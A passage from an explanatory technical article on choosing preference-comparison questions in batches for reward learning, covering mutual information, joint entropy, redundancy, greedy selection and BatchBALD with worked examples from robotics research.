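# Choosing preference questions in batches: greedy selection, joint entropy and medoids

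## Learning from comparisons, and why one question at a time is slow

Preference learning finds out what a person wants by showing them two options and asking which is better. The options can be two paths for a robot arm, two manoeuvres for a self-driving car or two replies from a language model. From the answers, a computer estimates a reward function, which gives every possible option a number that is higher the more the person would like it. In active preference learning, the computer also picks the questions, to learn as much as possible from each answer. Batch active preference learning picks several questions at once, before the person answers any of them. Roboticists at Stanford University, including Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, developed several of the batch methods because picking good questions one at a time was very slow.

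A person who compares two finished trajectories judges the robot's behaviour directly and needs no skill with the controls. Few people can steer a drone or a jointed arm well enough for a demonstration to show what they want. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) adds that people do not always want a machine to behave as they do, and cites a finding that people want their autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. Grading the robot's behaviour is also difficult. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out in a blog post that it is hard to rate a robot's grasp reliably on a scale from 0 to 10.

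The drawback of comparisons is that each one provides little information. A demonstration records what the person did at every time step, whereas a comparison yields a single binary answer, worth at most one bit. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this an important limitation of comparative feedback and gives it as the reason for choosing the questions actively.

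### From features to answers

The usual model starts from a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through over a short stretch of time. A handful of numbers, the features φ(ξ), summarise it. In the driving simulator that Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used, the features describe the car's distance to the closest lane, its speed, its heading and its distance to the other vehicle. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

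R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

The weight vector w contains an unknown number for each feature that measures how much this person cares about that feature. Learning the reward function means learning w.

When a person compares trajectories A and B, only the difference between their rewards matters. That difference is w·ψ, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference vector. Suppose there are two features, speed and clearance from obstacles, and the person's weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If trajectory A has features (2, 1) and trajectory B has (1, 3), then ψ is (1, −2) and w·ψ is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the person prefers B by one unit of reward. A pair with features (7, 4) and (6, 6) has the same ψ, so it is the same question under the model. Each question is therefore a point in feature-difference space, and two questions can be close together or far apart.

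People do not answer perfectly, least of all when the options are close. The standard model therefore makes the answer a matter of probability. Write I = +1 if the person picks A and I = −1 if the person picks B. Then

P(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ))

This is the logistic curve. Each answer has probability one half when w·ψ = 0. In the toy case, where w·ψ = −1, the person picks A with probability 0.27. If the gap were three units, they would pick the better option about 95% of the time.

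Multiplying w by any positive constant leaves the person's ranking of trajectories unchanged, so the researchers allow only vectors of length at most 1. Length still matters in the logistic formula, where a longer w implies more consistent answers. The list of features is a more questionable assumption. Bıyık and Sadigh wrote theirs by hand and left learning them to later work. If the person cares about something that no feature captures, no choice of questions will reveal it.

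### The belief, and why it takes the form of samples

What the computer knows about w at any moment is a probability distribution, the belief p(w). Before the first question Palan and colleagues, when they have no demonstrations to go on, take it to be uniform over the unit ball, meaning that every weight vector of length at most 1 is equally likely. Each answer then changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

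p(w | I) ∝ P(I | w) p(w)

Weight vectors that made the answer likely gain, and the others lose.

The belief this rule produces is hard to compute with. After twenty answers, it is a product of twenty logistic functions, each varying along its own direction, over a ball in four or six dimensions. That product has no standard form with a known mean, and normalizing it would require integrating it over the whole ball. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore represent the belief by M weight vectors drawn from it, with M = 1,000 in their experiments. They approximate any expectation over w by averaging over these samples, and they use the mean of the samples as their estimate of w.

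An adaptive Metropolis algorithm draws the samples by taking a random walk through the space of weight vectors. At each step it proposes a small move and compares the belief at the new point with the belief at the old one. It always moves if the new value is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. The normalizing integral cancels out of this ratio, so it doesn't have to be computed. The adaptive version tunes its proposals using the path it has already taken. Neighbouring points on the walk resemble each other, so a thousand useful samples can take many more than a thousand steps, and the walk has to run again whenever a new answer changes the belief.

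To speed up the sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic curve with min(1, exp(I w·ψ)). This function equals 1 for every weight vector that agrees with the answer and falls exponentially for vectors that disagree. The drawback is that the values for the two possible answers no longer sum to one. In the toy case they are 0.37 for A and 1 for B, where the logistic curve gives 0.27 and 0.73.

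### Two scores for a single question

With a belief in hand, the computer needs a number that says how good a question is. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed volume removal. Take the belief, multiply it by the probability of an answer, and do not rescale it afterwards: the mass that has gone missing is the volume that this answer removes. A question has two possible answers, and its score is the smaller of the two volumes:

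volume removal = min { E[1 − P(I = +1 | w)], E[1 − P(I = −1 | w)] }

where E is the average over the belief. The intuition is that a good question rules out a lot of the belief even if the person gives the less helpful answer.

The alternative is mutual information, the expected drop in uncertainty about w from hearing the answer. Uncertainty here means entropy, H, measured in bits:

mutual information = H(w) − E[H(w | I)]

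On the samples this comes to an average that is easy to compute. For each answer I, let P̄(I) be the mean of P(I | w) over the M samples. Then

mutual information ≈ (1/M) Σ_I Σ_w P(I | w) log₂( P(I | w) / P̄(I) )

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rearranged the same quantity into a form that is easier to read:

mutual information = H(I) − E[H(I | w)]

H(I) is the computer's uncertainty about the person's answer. The term subtracted from it is the uncertainty that would remain if w were known, which comes from the person's own wavering. A good question is one that the person can answer without hesitation but whose answer the computer cannot predict.

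The subtraction lowers the value of questions that the person would find hard to answer. Suppose a question has two options so alike that every sampled w gives each answer probability one half. The computer's uncertainty about the answer is one bit, the maximum, but so is the person's, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. Now take a question on which half of the samples predict A almost surely and the other half predict B almost surely. The computer's uncertainty is again one bit, but the person's is nearly zero, so the mutual information is almost one bit. If the two halves instead predicted A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it would be about 0.53 bits. Volume removal gives all three questions the same score, one half, because each answer has probability one half when averaged over the samples.

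Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question whose options are identical, and which therefore can teach nothing, is a global optimum of volume removal. They illustrate a milder form of the problem with a robot that must learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in half by offering a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. They say the score works in practice only because the optimiser tends to get stuck in local optima, which are often better questions than the global one. The proof requires the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one. Under the capped approximation they do not, and a pair of identical options would remove no volume, so the theorem applies to the score as defined but not necessarily to every program that uses it.

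Experiments favour mutual information too. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two scores with simulated users in four environments and with real people in three, one of them a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each score. Volume removal led to more wrong answers, especially in the early questions, and learning was significantly faster with mutual information in every case. Mutual information also requires no more computation, in order of magnitude. These advantages explain why the two main papers on batches use different scores. Bıyık and Sadigh used volume removal in 2018, and Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh used mutual information in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024).

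### One turn of the loop

Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution, so the one-at-a-time method looks only one question ahead. Each turn begins with the sampler drawing a fresh set of weight vectors from the current belief. The computer then searches for a question. In the original method, it optimises over continuous trajectories, adjusting the starting state and two whole sequences of robot actions until the score stops rising. The person watches the two trajectories and picks one, the computer multiplies the belief by the likelihood of that answer, and the sampler starts again.

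The search can be large because each question has two trajectories, each trajectory has an action at every time step, and each action has several components. For the simulated Fetch robot arm, each trajectory has 19 actions with seven components each, so a question requires choosing 2 × 7 × 19 = 266 numbers, plus the starting state. Bıyık and colleagues had to shorten the time horizons of their environments to keep the search manageable, but the one-at-a-time method still could not produce Fetch questions in a reasonable time.

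Under the linear model, updating the belief takes little computation, and most of the work is in the resampling. With a richer model, such as a Gaussian process (a flexible way of fitting a curve of unknown shape), refitting after every answer also takes substantial computation. The person has to wait for all of this, because the next question depends on the answer just given. According to the 2024 paper, participants in the user study by Palan and colleagues complained about the speed.

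Adding annotators doesn't speed up the one-at-a-time loop either, because the second question depends on the answer to the first. With ten annotators, nine would be idle while one answered. If the ten share roughly the same preferences, they could in principle answer a batch of ten questions in the time it takes to answer one.

### How slow, and how fair the comparison is

Both papers report the computing time per question for batches of ten. The ranges in the table cover the rules for filling a batch, four in the 2018 paper and six in the 2024 paper. Besides Driver and Fetch, the environments are a spacecraft that has to land, a swimming robot, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, and a car that has to climb to a flag.

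| Seconds per question | One at a time, 2018 | Batches of ten, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | Batches of ten, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 | 36.42 | 2.85–3.28 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 | 69.42 | 3.02–3.36 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 | 146.32 | 2.87–3.29 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 | 46.21 | 2.88–3.31 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8–4.0 | – | – |
| Fetch | – | – | no result | 3.33–3.70 |

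The researchers' blog post for the Stanford AI Lab summarizes the 2018 figures as a speed-up "of factor 15 to 50". Without that speed-up, the system would be unusable for the person answering. In the 2018 user study, each participant answered 150 questions per environment. Generating 150 Tosser questions one at a time, at 149.3 seconds each, would mean more than six hours of waiting, compared with about ten minutes at the batch rate. The one-at-a-time method might well need fewer questions, but hardly few enough to close that gap.

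However, the figures don't show how much of the speed-up comes from batching, because the batch methods also used an easier search. The one-at-a-time method optimised over continuous trajectories, while the batch methods only scored a pool of K = 500,000 questions that the researchers had sampled in advance. The researchers made this switch because a small change to a trajectory hardly alters the score, so a continuous search for ten good questions is liable to return nearly the same question ten times.

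The 2024 figures suggest that batching by itself makes generating questions about ten times faster, which matches the batch size, and that the rest of the "15 to 50" comes from searching a pool. Bıyık and colleagues timed the generation of each batch and divided by ten, so 2.85 seconds per question in Driver means a round of 28.5 seconds. The one-at-a-time method took 36.42 seconds for a round that produced one question. The two rounds took almost the same time, so nearly all of the gain in Driver comes from getting ten questions per round. In Swimmer, a batch round took about 29 seconds and a one-at-a-time round 146, a fivefold difference that batching doesn't explain. The simplest batch rule scores the whole pool and keeps the ten best questions, and keeping only the best one would take about as long. A one-at-a-time method that searched the pool should therefore need roughly 29 seconds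 per question in either environment, about ten times as long as the batch method.

Bıyık and Sadigh raised this objection in 2018, acknowledging that the set-up could bias the computing times. They replied that sampling the pool is easy to spread over many processors, whereas a one-at-a-time method with a pool would still have to run the sampler and search the pool for every question, and that work cannot run in parallel across questions. In 2024 Bıyık and colleagues added that a batch method computes the mutual information values only once every k questions, where k is the batch size, while the one-at-a-time method computes them for every question. They also inferred from their runs at different batch sizes that a pool-based one-at-a-time method would be much slower than batches. These arguments are partly convincing. They are consistent with the factor of ten but do not account for the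 larger factors. Timing the one-at-a-time method with a pool would have settled the matter, but neither table of times includes it.

They are less clear about how a pool would affect the quality of one-at-a-time questions. The 2024 paper warns in its discussion that restricting the search to a pool could make the one-at-a-time method learn less well. Yet in its results section it predicts that the method would beat the best batch rule if given the same pool, and reports that the continuous search had failed in Lunar Lander and Tosser. The warning could still be right for other environments, but there is little reason to apply it to those two.

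### What a batch gives up

Batching has a drawback no matter how fast the computer is, because the answer to one question can't inform the choice of any other in the same batch. The algorithm chooses all ten questions using the belief it had before the first was answered.

Three questions asked in a batch can reveal less than three asked one at a time. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to move, and the person's ideal speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. If the person always picks the option nearer to the ideal, a choice between 4 and 6 reveals whether it is below or above 5. When the questions are asked one at a time, each answer determines which half to split next, so three questions narrow the ideal to an interval 1.25 metres per second wide. In a batch, all three questions must be chosen in advance. The best choice splits the range at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, which leaves an interval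 2.5 wide.

Batching also delays the decision to stop. Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that, if every question carries a penalty, a system that chooses questions by mutual information should stop as soon as no question is worth more than its penalty. A system that asks one question at a time can check this after every answer. With batches of ten, it can check only after every tenth answer, and may by then have asked several questions that were not worth asking.

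The cuts at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 are a well-chosen batch. On their own, 2.5 and 7.5 are mediocre questions, because the computer can predict the answer to each three times out of four. The best single cut is at 5, and the next best are right beside it. A computer that chose its batch by individual score would therefore ask three questions at or very near 5, and would usually end with an interval about 5 wide, no better than after one question.

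## What a whole set of answers tells: joint entropy and joint information

Adding up individual scores favours three cuts near 5 over cuts that are spread out. Suppose every ideal speed from 0 to 10 is equally likely and the person never errs. With cuts at 4.9, 5 and 5.1, each answer alone gives almost exactly one bit, and the three scores add up to 2.999 bits. The scores for cuts at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 add up to only 2.623 bits. The worse batch gets the higher total because its sum counts the same information three times. If the first answer shows that the ideal is below 4.9, for example, the other two answers follow. To compare batches properly, the computer has to measure how much information the answers give as a set.

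### From one answer to a pattern of answers

A batch of k questions has 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers. The joint entropy is the computer's uncertainty about which of these patterns will come back:

H(I₁,…,Iₖ) = −Σ P̄(I₁,…,Iₖ) log₂ P̄(I₁,…,Iₖ)

The sum runs over all the patterns, and P̄ is the probability of a pattern under the current belief. To estimate it, the computer multiplies the probabilities of the k answers under each sampled weight vector, then averages the products over the M samples. The multiplication must come first, because averaging first would treat the answers as independent. For example, suppose a batch contains two copies of a question on which half of the samples predict A for certain and the other half B. Multiplying first gives "A twice" and "B twice" a probability of one half each, and the mixed patterns zero, whereas averaging first would give each of the four patterns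 one quarter.

For the cuts at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, four patterns are possible and equally likely, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. For the cuts at 4.9, 5 and 5.1, two patterns have probability 0.49 and two have 0.01, so the joint entropy is 1.14 bits, and the better batch now ranks first.

Joint entropy includes any uncertainty that comes from the person's own wavering. What the computer really wants is the joint mutual information, which Bıyık and colleagues made their objective in 2024: the expected drop in uncertainty about w from hearing all k answers, H(w) − E[H(w | I₁,…,Iₖ)]. The rearrangement that works for a single question works here too, and turns this into H(I₁,…,Iₖ) − E[H(I₁,…,Iₖ | w)]. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, use the same quantity to choose which images a person should label for a neural network, and they simplify the subtracted term. Once w is known,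 the answers are independent, because the model treats every error as a fresh accident. The entropies of independent answers add up, so

joint mutual information = H(I₁,…,Iₖ) − Σ E[H(Iᵢ | w)]

If the person never errs, w determines every answer, so each H(Iᵢ | w) is zero and the joint mutual information equals the joint entropy.

### Eight directions and three questions

A small example with two features shows how the answers interact. Let w point in one of eight directions, equally spaced around a circle and numbered 1 to 8. The belief gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Each question divides the circle along a line through its centre, perpendicular to ψ. The person never errs, so they pick the first option if w lies on one side of the line and the second if it lies on the other.

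Question A separates directions 1–4 from the rest, question A′ separates 2–5, and question B separates 3–6. The ψ of A′ is therefore rotated 45 degrees from that of A, and the ψ of B is rotated 90 degrees. Alone, A and A′ each split the belief in half and give 1 bit, while B splits it 0.4 to 0.6 and gives 0.971 bits. A computer that chose two questions by their individual scores would choose A and A′.

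| Answers | A and A′ | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| First option both times | 0.4 (directions 2, 3, 4) | 0.2 (3, 4) |
| First option to A only | 0.1 (1) | 0.3 (1, 2) |
| First option to the other question only | 0.1 (5) | 0.2 (5, 6) |
| Second option both times | 0.4 (6, 7, 8) | 0.3 (7, 8) |
| Joint entropy | 1.722 bits | 1.971 bits |

A and B together give a quarter of a bit more than A and A′, although B is the weakest of the three questions on its own. The answer to A predicts the answer to A′ correctly four times out of five, so A′ adds only 0.722 bits. The answer to A doesn't help predict the answer to B, because the chance that w lies in directions 3–6 is still 0.4 whichever option the person picked. B therefore adds its full 0.971 bits.

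These figures depend on the belief as well as the angles. If directions 1, 3, 5 and 7 each had a probability of one quarter and the others had zero, A and A′ would give two bits together, even though their ψ vectors would still be only 45 degrees apart. Closeness in feature-difference space is a useful sign that two questions overlap, but it does not measure how much they overlap.

### Redundancy

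The redundancy of a batch is the sum of the information each answer gives alone, minus the information all the answers give together. For A and A′ it is 2 − 1.722 = 0.278 bits, and for A and B it is zero. The person's wavering enters both sides of the subtraction as the same sum, Σ E[H(Iᵢ | w)], and cancels out:

redundancy = H(I₁) + … + H(Iₖ) − H(I₁,…,Iₖ)

Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that this is the total correlation of the answers. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the answers are independent under the belief. The sum of the individual scores is therefore an upper bound on the information a batch can give, as Kirsch and colleagues also prove, and the bound can be very loose. In the eight-direction example, the scores of A, A′ and B add up to 2.971 bits, which is more than the entire uncertainty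 about w, 2.922 bits. Together, the three answers give 2.446 bits.

A question's contribution also shrinks as the batch grows. B adds 0.971 bits to a batch that contains A, but only 0.725 bits to one that contains both A and A′. Kirsch and colleagues prove that adding questions to any batch never increases what another question would contribute to it. Their proof relies on the answers being independent once w is known.

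Comparing questions two at a time accounts for most of the redundancy in this example, but not all of it. A and A′ share 0.278 bits, A′ and B share 0.125, and A and B share none, for a total of 0.403 bits. The true redundancy of the three is 0.525 bits. The pairwise total is lower because the answers to A and A′ together predict the answer to B better than either does alone. Rubashevskii and colleagues still keep only the pairwise terms in their approximation, since the exact figure takes too long to compute for large batches.

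Some redundancy is unavoidable when there are few features. Three lines through the centre of a circle cut it into six sectors, so two of the eight patterns of answers to A, A′ and B cannot occur. Ten such lines make at most 20 sectors. With two features, a person who makes no errors can therefore produce at most 20 of the 1,024 patterns, and a batch of ten questions can give at most 4.3 bits, however well the computer chooses it. Ten questions asked one at a time could give nearly ten bits, because each new line can halve the sector left by the earlier answers. The limit for a batch rises with the number of features. With four, as in the driving simulator, ten questions allow up to 260 patterns, or about 8 bits.

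### What the 2018 objective has to mean

Bıyık and Sadigh wrote the objective of their 2018 paper as H(I₁,…,I_b | w), where b is the batch size. In standard notation, the bar means that w is known. Under their own model, answers are independent once w is known, so this entropy would split exactly into a sum:

H(I₁,…,I_b | w) = H(I₁ | w) + … + H(I_b | w)

The best batch would then be the b questions with the highest individual scores, and there would be no reason to diversify it. It would also contain the wrong questions. H(Iᵢ | w), the term that mutual information subtracts, measures how unsure the person is of their own answer, so the highest scores would go to questions whose options the person could not tell apart.

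In Bıyık and Sadigh's joint objective, the w after the bar must stand for the current distribution of w rather than a known value, so the objective is the joint entropy H(I₁,…,I_b) under that distribution. To reduce this objective to taking the top b questions, they assume that the answers are independent, and they immediately say that this assumption is not valid. It would be valid if w were known, and fails only when w is uncertain, because the answer to one question then changes the belief about w and therefore the prediction for the next answer. They also introduce the entropy as another way of looking at volume removal, which depends on answer probabilities averaged over the belief. Their claim that similar questions are redundant follows from this reading. The 2024 objective avoids the ambiguity because it is written as a reduction in the entropy of w.

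*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a related shortcut. It writes the first entropy in its information gain at the most probable weight vector w, instead of averaging over the belief. People rank several robot behaviours in each question, but the questions are asked one at a time, so there is no batch to diversify. In a batch, the shortcut would hide all redundancy, because fixing w at any one value makes the answers independent. A copy of the best question would then score as much as the original.

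### Why entropy is not enough when people waver

Joint entropy is a safe objective only when the person answering rarely errs. If a question offers two identical options, the person can only choose at random, so the answer has one bit of entropy but gives no information about their preferences. Ten such questions have a joint entropy of ten bits, the maximum for ten answers, and zero redundancy, because the answers are independent. A batch that gives no information can therefore score perfectly on both entropy and diversity.

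Volume removal fails for the same reason. In the proof that Bıyık and colleagues gave in 2019, the quantity at stake is the volume that an answer can be expected to remove, which over the samples comes to

1 − P̄(+1)² − P̄(−1)²

The two probabilities add up to one, so the sum of their squares is smallest when both are one half, as they are for a question with identical options. Neither the formula nor the entropy H(I) accounts for how sure any particular w would make the person. Both scores rise as the average probability approaches one half, so they rank two-option questions in the same order.

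Asking more of these questions makes the illusion worse. Bıyık's 2022 thesis states the batch problem as removing as much volume as possible whatever the person answers. Each coin-toss answer halves the weight of every w, so ten of them leave 1/1,024 of the original mass. By the formula, 99.9% of the belief has been removed, but rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one gives back exactly the original belief.

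Local optima keep volume removal from failing in a continuous search, but they don't protect the batch methods, which score a whole pool instead. A pool with few near-identical pairs can protect them, and so can the capped answer curve if the program uses it for scoring as well as for sampling.

Joint mutual information removes the problem, as mutual information does for a single question. If two questions each split the samples in half, with one half predicting A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the two splits are independent, then the answers have a joint entropy of 2 bits, the same as two coin tosses. Their joint mutual information is 1.06 bits, compared with zero for the coin tosses.

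Dennler and colleagues describe this subtraction geometrically for a linear reward. The computer is least sure of the answer when the options have equal reward under its current estimate of w, which means that ψ is at right angles to the estimate. The person is most sure when the options are far apart, which means that ψ is long. Near-identical options nearly meet the first condition because their rewards are almost equal, but they fail the second because ψ is short.

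The same picture explains why the best individual questions tend to crowd together. With two features, only one line lies at right angles to the estimate, so all the high-scoring questions have their ψ near that line. With four features, the directions at right angles to the estimate form a three-dimensional space, so a batch can contain long ψ vectors at right angles to both the estimate and each other.

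### The value of asking again

Asking the same question twice provides more information than asking it once if the person sometimes errs, but not if they never do. Suppose two hypotheses about w are equally likely, a question distinguishes them, and the person answers correctly 80% of the time. One answer then gives 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information.

If the person answers the same question twice and the errors are independent, the two answers disagree 32% of the time and cancel out. In the other 68% of cases they agree, and the hypothesis they favour has a probability of 0.94. On average the two answers give 0.461 bits, so the repeat adds 0.183 bits. A third answer would add 0.133 bits.

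Question A in the eight-direction example is a question of this kind, since it splits the belief in half. The figures for a person who is right 80% of the time can therefore stand beside the earlier ones:

| Two questions | Person never errs | Person is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.971 bits | 0.546 bits |
| A and A′ | 1.722 bits | 0.522 bits |
| A asked twice | 1.000 bits | 0.461 bits |

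With the noisier person, the batches rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller. Choosing B instead of a second A nearly doubles the information from an unerring person but adds less than a fifth with the noisier one. Choosing B instead of A′ gains 0.024 bits, a tenth of the gain with the unerring person. As people become less reliable, each answer gives less information about w and so about the other answers. Diversity within a batch therefore helps most when people answer consistently.

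Repeating a hard question is seldom the best use of the second slot, though. In the logistic model, a person is right 80% of the time when the two options differ by 1.39 units of reward. A question whose ψ has the same direction and twice the length doubles that gap and raises the accuracy to 94%. One answer to the longer question gives 0.677 bits, which is more than two answers to the shorter one give together. The computer can ask the longer question only if the pool contains such a pair.

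The value of a repeated question also depends on the errors being independent. Someone who sees the same pair of trajectories twice in one batch may remember the first answer and give it again, and someone misled by a detail that no feature captures is likely to be misled again. The second answer then adds little or nothing, but the formula still assigns it 0.183 bits, and the belief update counts a repeated error as further evidence. Having two people with the same preferences answer one copy each removes the memory problem, but the same detail could still mislead them both.

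## Scoring questions singly or jointly: greedy selection against joint optimisation

Joint mutual information gives every batch a score, but finding a batch that scores well also requires a set of candidate questions and a search method that doesn't try every combination.

### The candidate pool

Before asking the first question, Bıyık and colleagues build a pool of K = 500,000 questions for each environment. In their 2024 experiments, they made the trajectories by simulating random actions from a fixed starting state. Most of these trajectories are clumsy, but a person who compares two bad landings still shows how they weigh speed against heading, so the pool only has to cover the feature space well. The linear model represents each question only by its feature difference vector ψ, so the computer can calculate all 500,000 vectors once and use them in every round, as Bıyık and Sadigh did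 in 2018.

At the start of each round, the computer draws fresh samples from the belief, uses them to calculate the mutual information of every question in the pool, and keeps the N = 200 questions that score highest. It then chooses the batch from this set, which is 20 times the size of a batch of ten. A larger pool can contain better questions, but scoring time rises in proportion to the pool size K.

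The pool replaces the one-at-a-time method's continuous search, which can easily return nearly the same question ten times. A rule against exact repeats would hardly help, because a tiny change to one action makes a different question with almost the same score. With a pool, the computer scores every question, including those far from the best one, and can compare them all. A dense pool also contains near-copies, so using a pool allows a varied batch but doesn't guarantee one.

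Reducing the pool to 200 questions can remove that possibility, because the reduction keeps the questions with the highest individual scores. In the robot speed example, suppose the pool has 500,000 cuts, evenly spaced between 0 and 10 metres per second. The best 200 all lie between 4.998 and 5.002, and any ten of them together give barely more than one bit. The loss should be smaller with four or six features, where high-scoring questions can have ψ vectors in many directions. Bıyık and colleagues describe the reduction as optional, but they used it in their experiments.

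### Two procedures called greedy

Computer scientists call a procedure greedy if it always takes what looks best at the moment and never revises a choice. The papers on batches use the word for two different procedures.

In the robotics papers, greedy selection means top-k selection, which scores every question separately and takes the k best. Bıyık and Sadigh assume that the answers are independent, which splits their joint objective into k separate maximisations. The only remaining link is the condition that the k questions use different pairs of trajectories, and two nearly identical pairs meet that condition.

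A figure in the 2018 paper shows 16 questions as points in a two-dimensional feature-difference space, from which each rule selects five. Top-k selection takes five neighbours in the centre, where ψ is near zero and the entropy of the answer is highest. The 2024 paper uses the same drawing with mutual information as the score, and again describes the scores as highest in the centre. If the centre is the point where ψ = 0, this cannot be right, because Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that a question with identical options has the lowest mutual information. The highest-scoring questions would then have long ψ vectors, and in a dense pool they would also cluster, but away from the centre.

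Greedy selection adds one question at a time, scoring each candidate by what it would add to the questions already in the batch. Kirsch and colleagues point out that a greedy algorithm returns the k questions with the highest individual scores if the score of a batch is the sum of those scores. A candidate then adds the same amount whatever else the batch contains. Greedy selection and top-k selection therefore differ only in how they score a batch.

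In the eight-direction example, top-k selection with k = 2 takes A and A′, which together give 1.722 bits. Step-by-step selection may also start with A, but it then takes B, which adds more than A′ would, for a total of 1.971 bits. Since A and A′ tie for first place, it could equally start with A′, and it cannot undo that choice later. It would then add B and end with 1.846 bits, because A′ and B overlap a little.

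### Searching over whole batches

The only sure way to find the best batch is to score every possible batch. There are C(200, 10) ≈ 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200. A computer that scored a million batches a second would need about 700 years, which is too long when a person is waiting for the next ten questions. If the pool had not been reduced to 200 questions, there would be about 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ batches.

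Simulated annealing is a general method for searching such large spaces without visiting every point. To choose a batch, it can start from ten random questions and propose swapping one of them for another from the reduced set. It accepts any swap that raises the joint information, and it accepts a swap that lowers it by d bits with probability exp(−d/T), where T is called the temperature. A swap that loses 0.1 bits has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 0.1 and almost none at T = 0.01. The temperature starts high, which lets the search leave a batch that no single swap can improve, and falls gradually until the search accepts only improvements.

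Annealing gives better results the longer it runs, but a long search would defeat the purpose of batching, so Bıyık and colleagues let it run no longer than the slowest of their own rules. In each environment, the slowest rule took about 0.4 seconds per question longer than the fastest, or four seconds per batch. Every rule first has to sample the weights and score the pool, so annealing probably had only about four seconds to search. It still beat top-k selection in all five environments.

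### BatchBALD

BatchBALD (Kirsch et al., 2019) builds a batch greedily, one item at a time, using joint mutual information as the score. BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, is a name for the mutual information of a single answer. BatchBALD works the same way for comparisons as for images.

Greedy selection starts with an empty batch. At each step, it calculates the joint mutual information the batch would have with each question in the pool added, then adds the question with the highest value. It stops when the batch has k questions. The first question chosen is always the one with the best individual score.

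Joint mutual information is the joint entropy minus a sum with one term for each question. The sum is easy to compute because the computer can calculate each term once per round. The joint entropy takes more work because it depends on every possible pattern of answers. Kirsch and colleagues save much of this work by storing a table with one row for each pattern of answers to the questions already in the batch and one column for each sampled w. Each entry is the probability of that pattern under that w. With three comparisons in the batch and 1,000 samples, the table has eight rows and 1,000 columns. To try a fourth question, the computer uses a single matrix multiplication to multiply every entry by the probabilities of the new question's two answers and average across the columns. This gives the probabilities of the 16 longer patterns, which the computer uses to calculate the joint entropy.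 The number of rows doubles each time a question joins the batch.

All the questions have to use the same sampled weight vectors. If each question had its own samples, the answers would look independent and the overlap would disappear from the calculation. Kirsch and colleagues draw each sample by randomly switching off parts of a neural network (dropout), and they switch off the same parts for every image.

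### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Step-by-step selection does not always find the best batch. In an example with two cuts on the speed range from 0 to 10 and a person who never errs, it first chooses the cut at 5, which gives 1 bit, and then a cut at 2.5 or 7.5, which adds half a bit. Cuts at 3.33 and 6.67 would give 1.585 bits, because they divide the range into three equal parts. Step-by-step selection cannot choose this pair, which leaves out the best single question, but it still gets 95% of the pair's information.

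These losses are limited because a question's contribution never grows as the batch fills up. A score with diminishing returns like this is called submodular. Adding a question also never reduces the joint information.

The limit follows from these two properties. Suppose the best batch of k questions would give G bits more than the current, unfinished batch. Adding all k of its questions to the current batch would raise the information by at least G. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those questions alone must sum to at least G, so at least one question would add G/k or more. Step-by-step selection takes the question that adds the most, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains.

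For k = 10, that fraction is 0.349, so the batch has at least 65% of the information of the best one. As k grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Kirsch and colleagues state it in this form, which comes from a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. This is the worst case; for the two cuts, the guarantee is 75% and the actual figure was 95%. The guarantee is also relative to the best batch in the set being searched. If that is a reduced set of 200 near-copies, step-by-step selection will get most of the information in the best batch of near-copies, which may be very little.

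Bıyık and Sadigh wrote in 2018 that measures of how typical a question is would have made their problem submodular, but they couldn't use them because they didn't know how likely the different control inputs were. BatchBALD doesn't need such a measure because the information it maximises is already submodular.

The guarantee also requires every question to cost the same. Morato, Andriotis and Khademi (2025), in *ConBatch-BAL*, apply step-by-step selection to images of buildings in Rotterdam, where the cost of a label can depend on how far an inspector has to travel. They point out that unequal costs may break the guarantee. Suppose a person has ten minutes to answer comparison questions. One question takes all ten minutes and gives 0.9 bits, while ten others take one minute each and give 0.8 bits each, without overlap. Step-by-step selection picks the long question, although the short ones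 would give 8 bits in total. One of the two rules that Morato and colleagues propose would prevent this by excluding any item that costs more than the remaining budget divided by the number of places left in the batch.

### What it would take for ten comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues tested annealing in 2024 but not BatchBALD. One of their rules adds questions one at a time, but it measures overlap by the distance between ψ vectors rather than calculating the joint information. They may have thought that calculation would be too slow, since they write that finding the optimal batch requires an exhaustive search over all possible responses.

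For ten comparisons, going through the responses is quick. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers. What makes the exact search hopeless is the number of batches, and from a reduced set of 200, step-by-step selection has to score only

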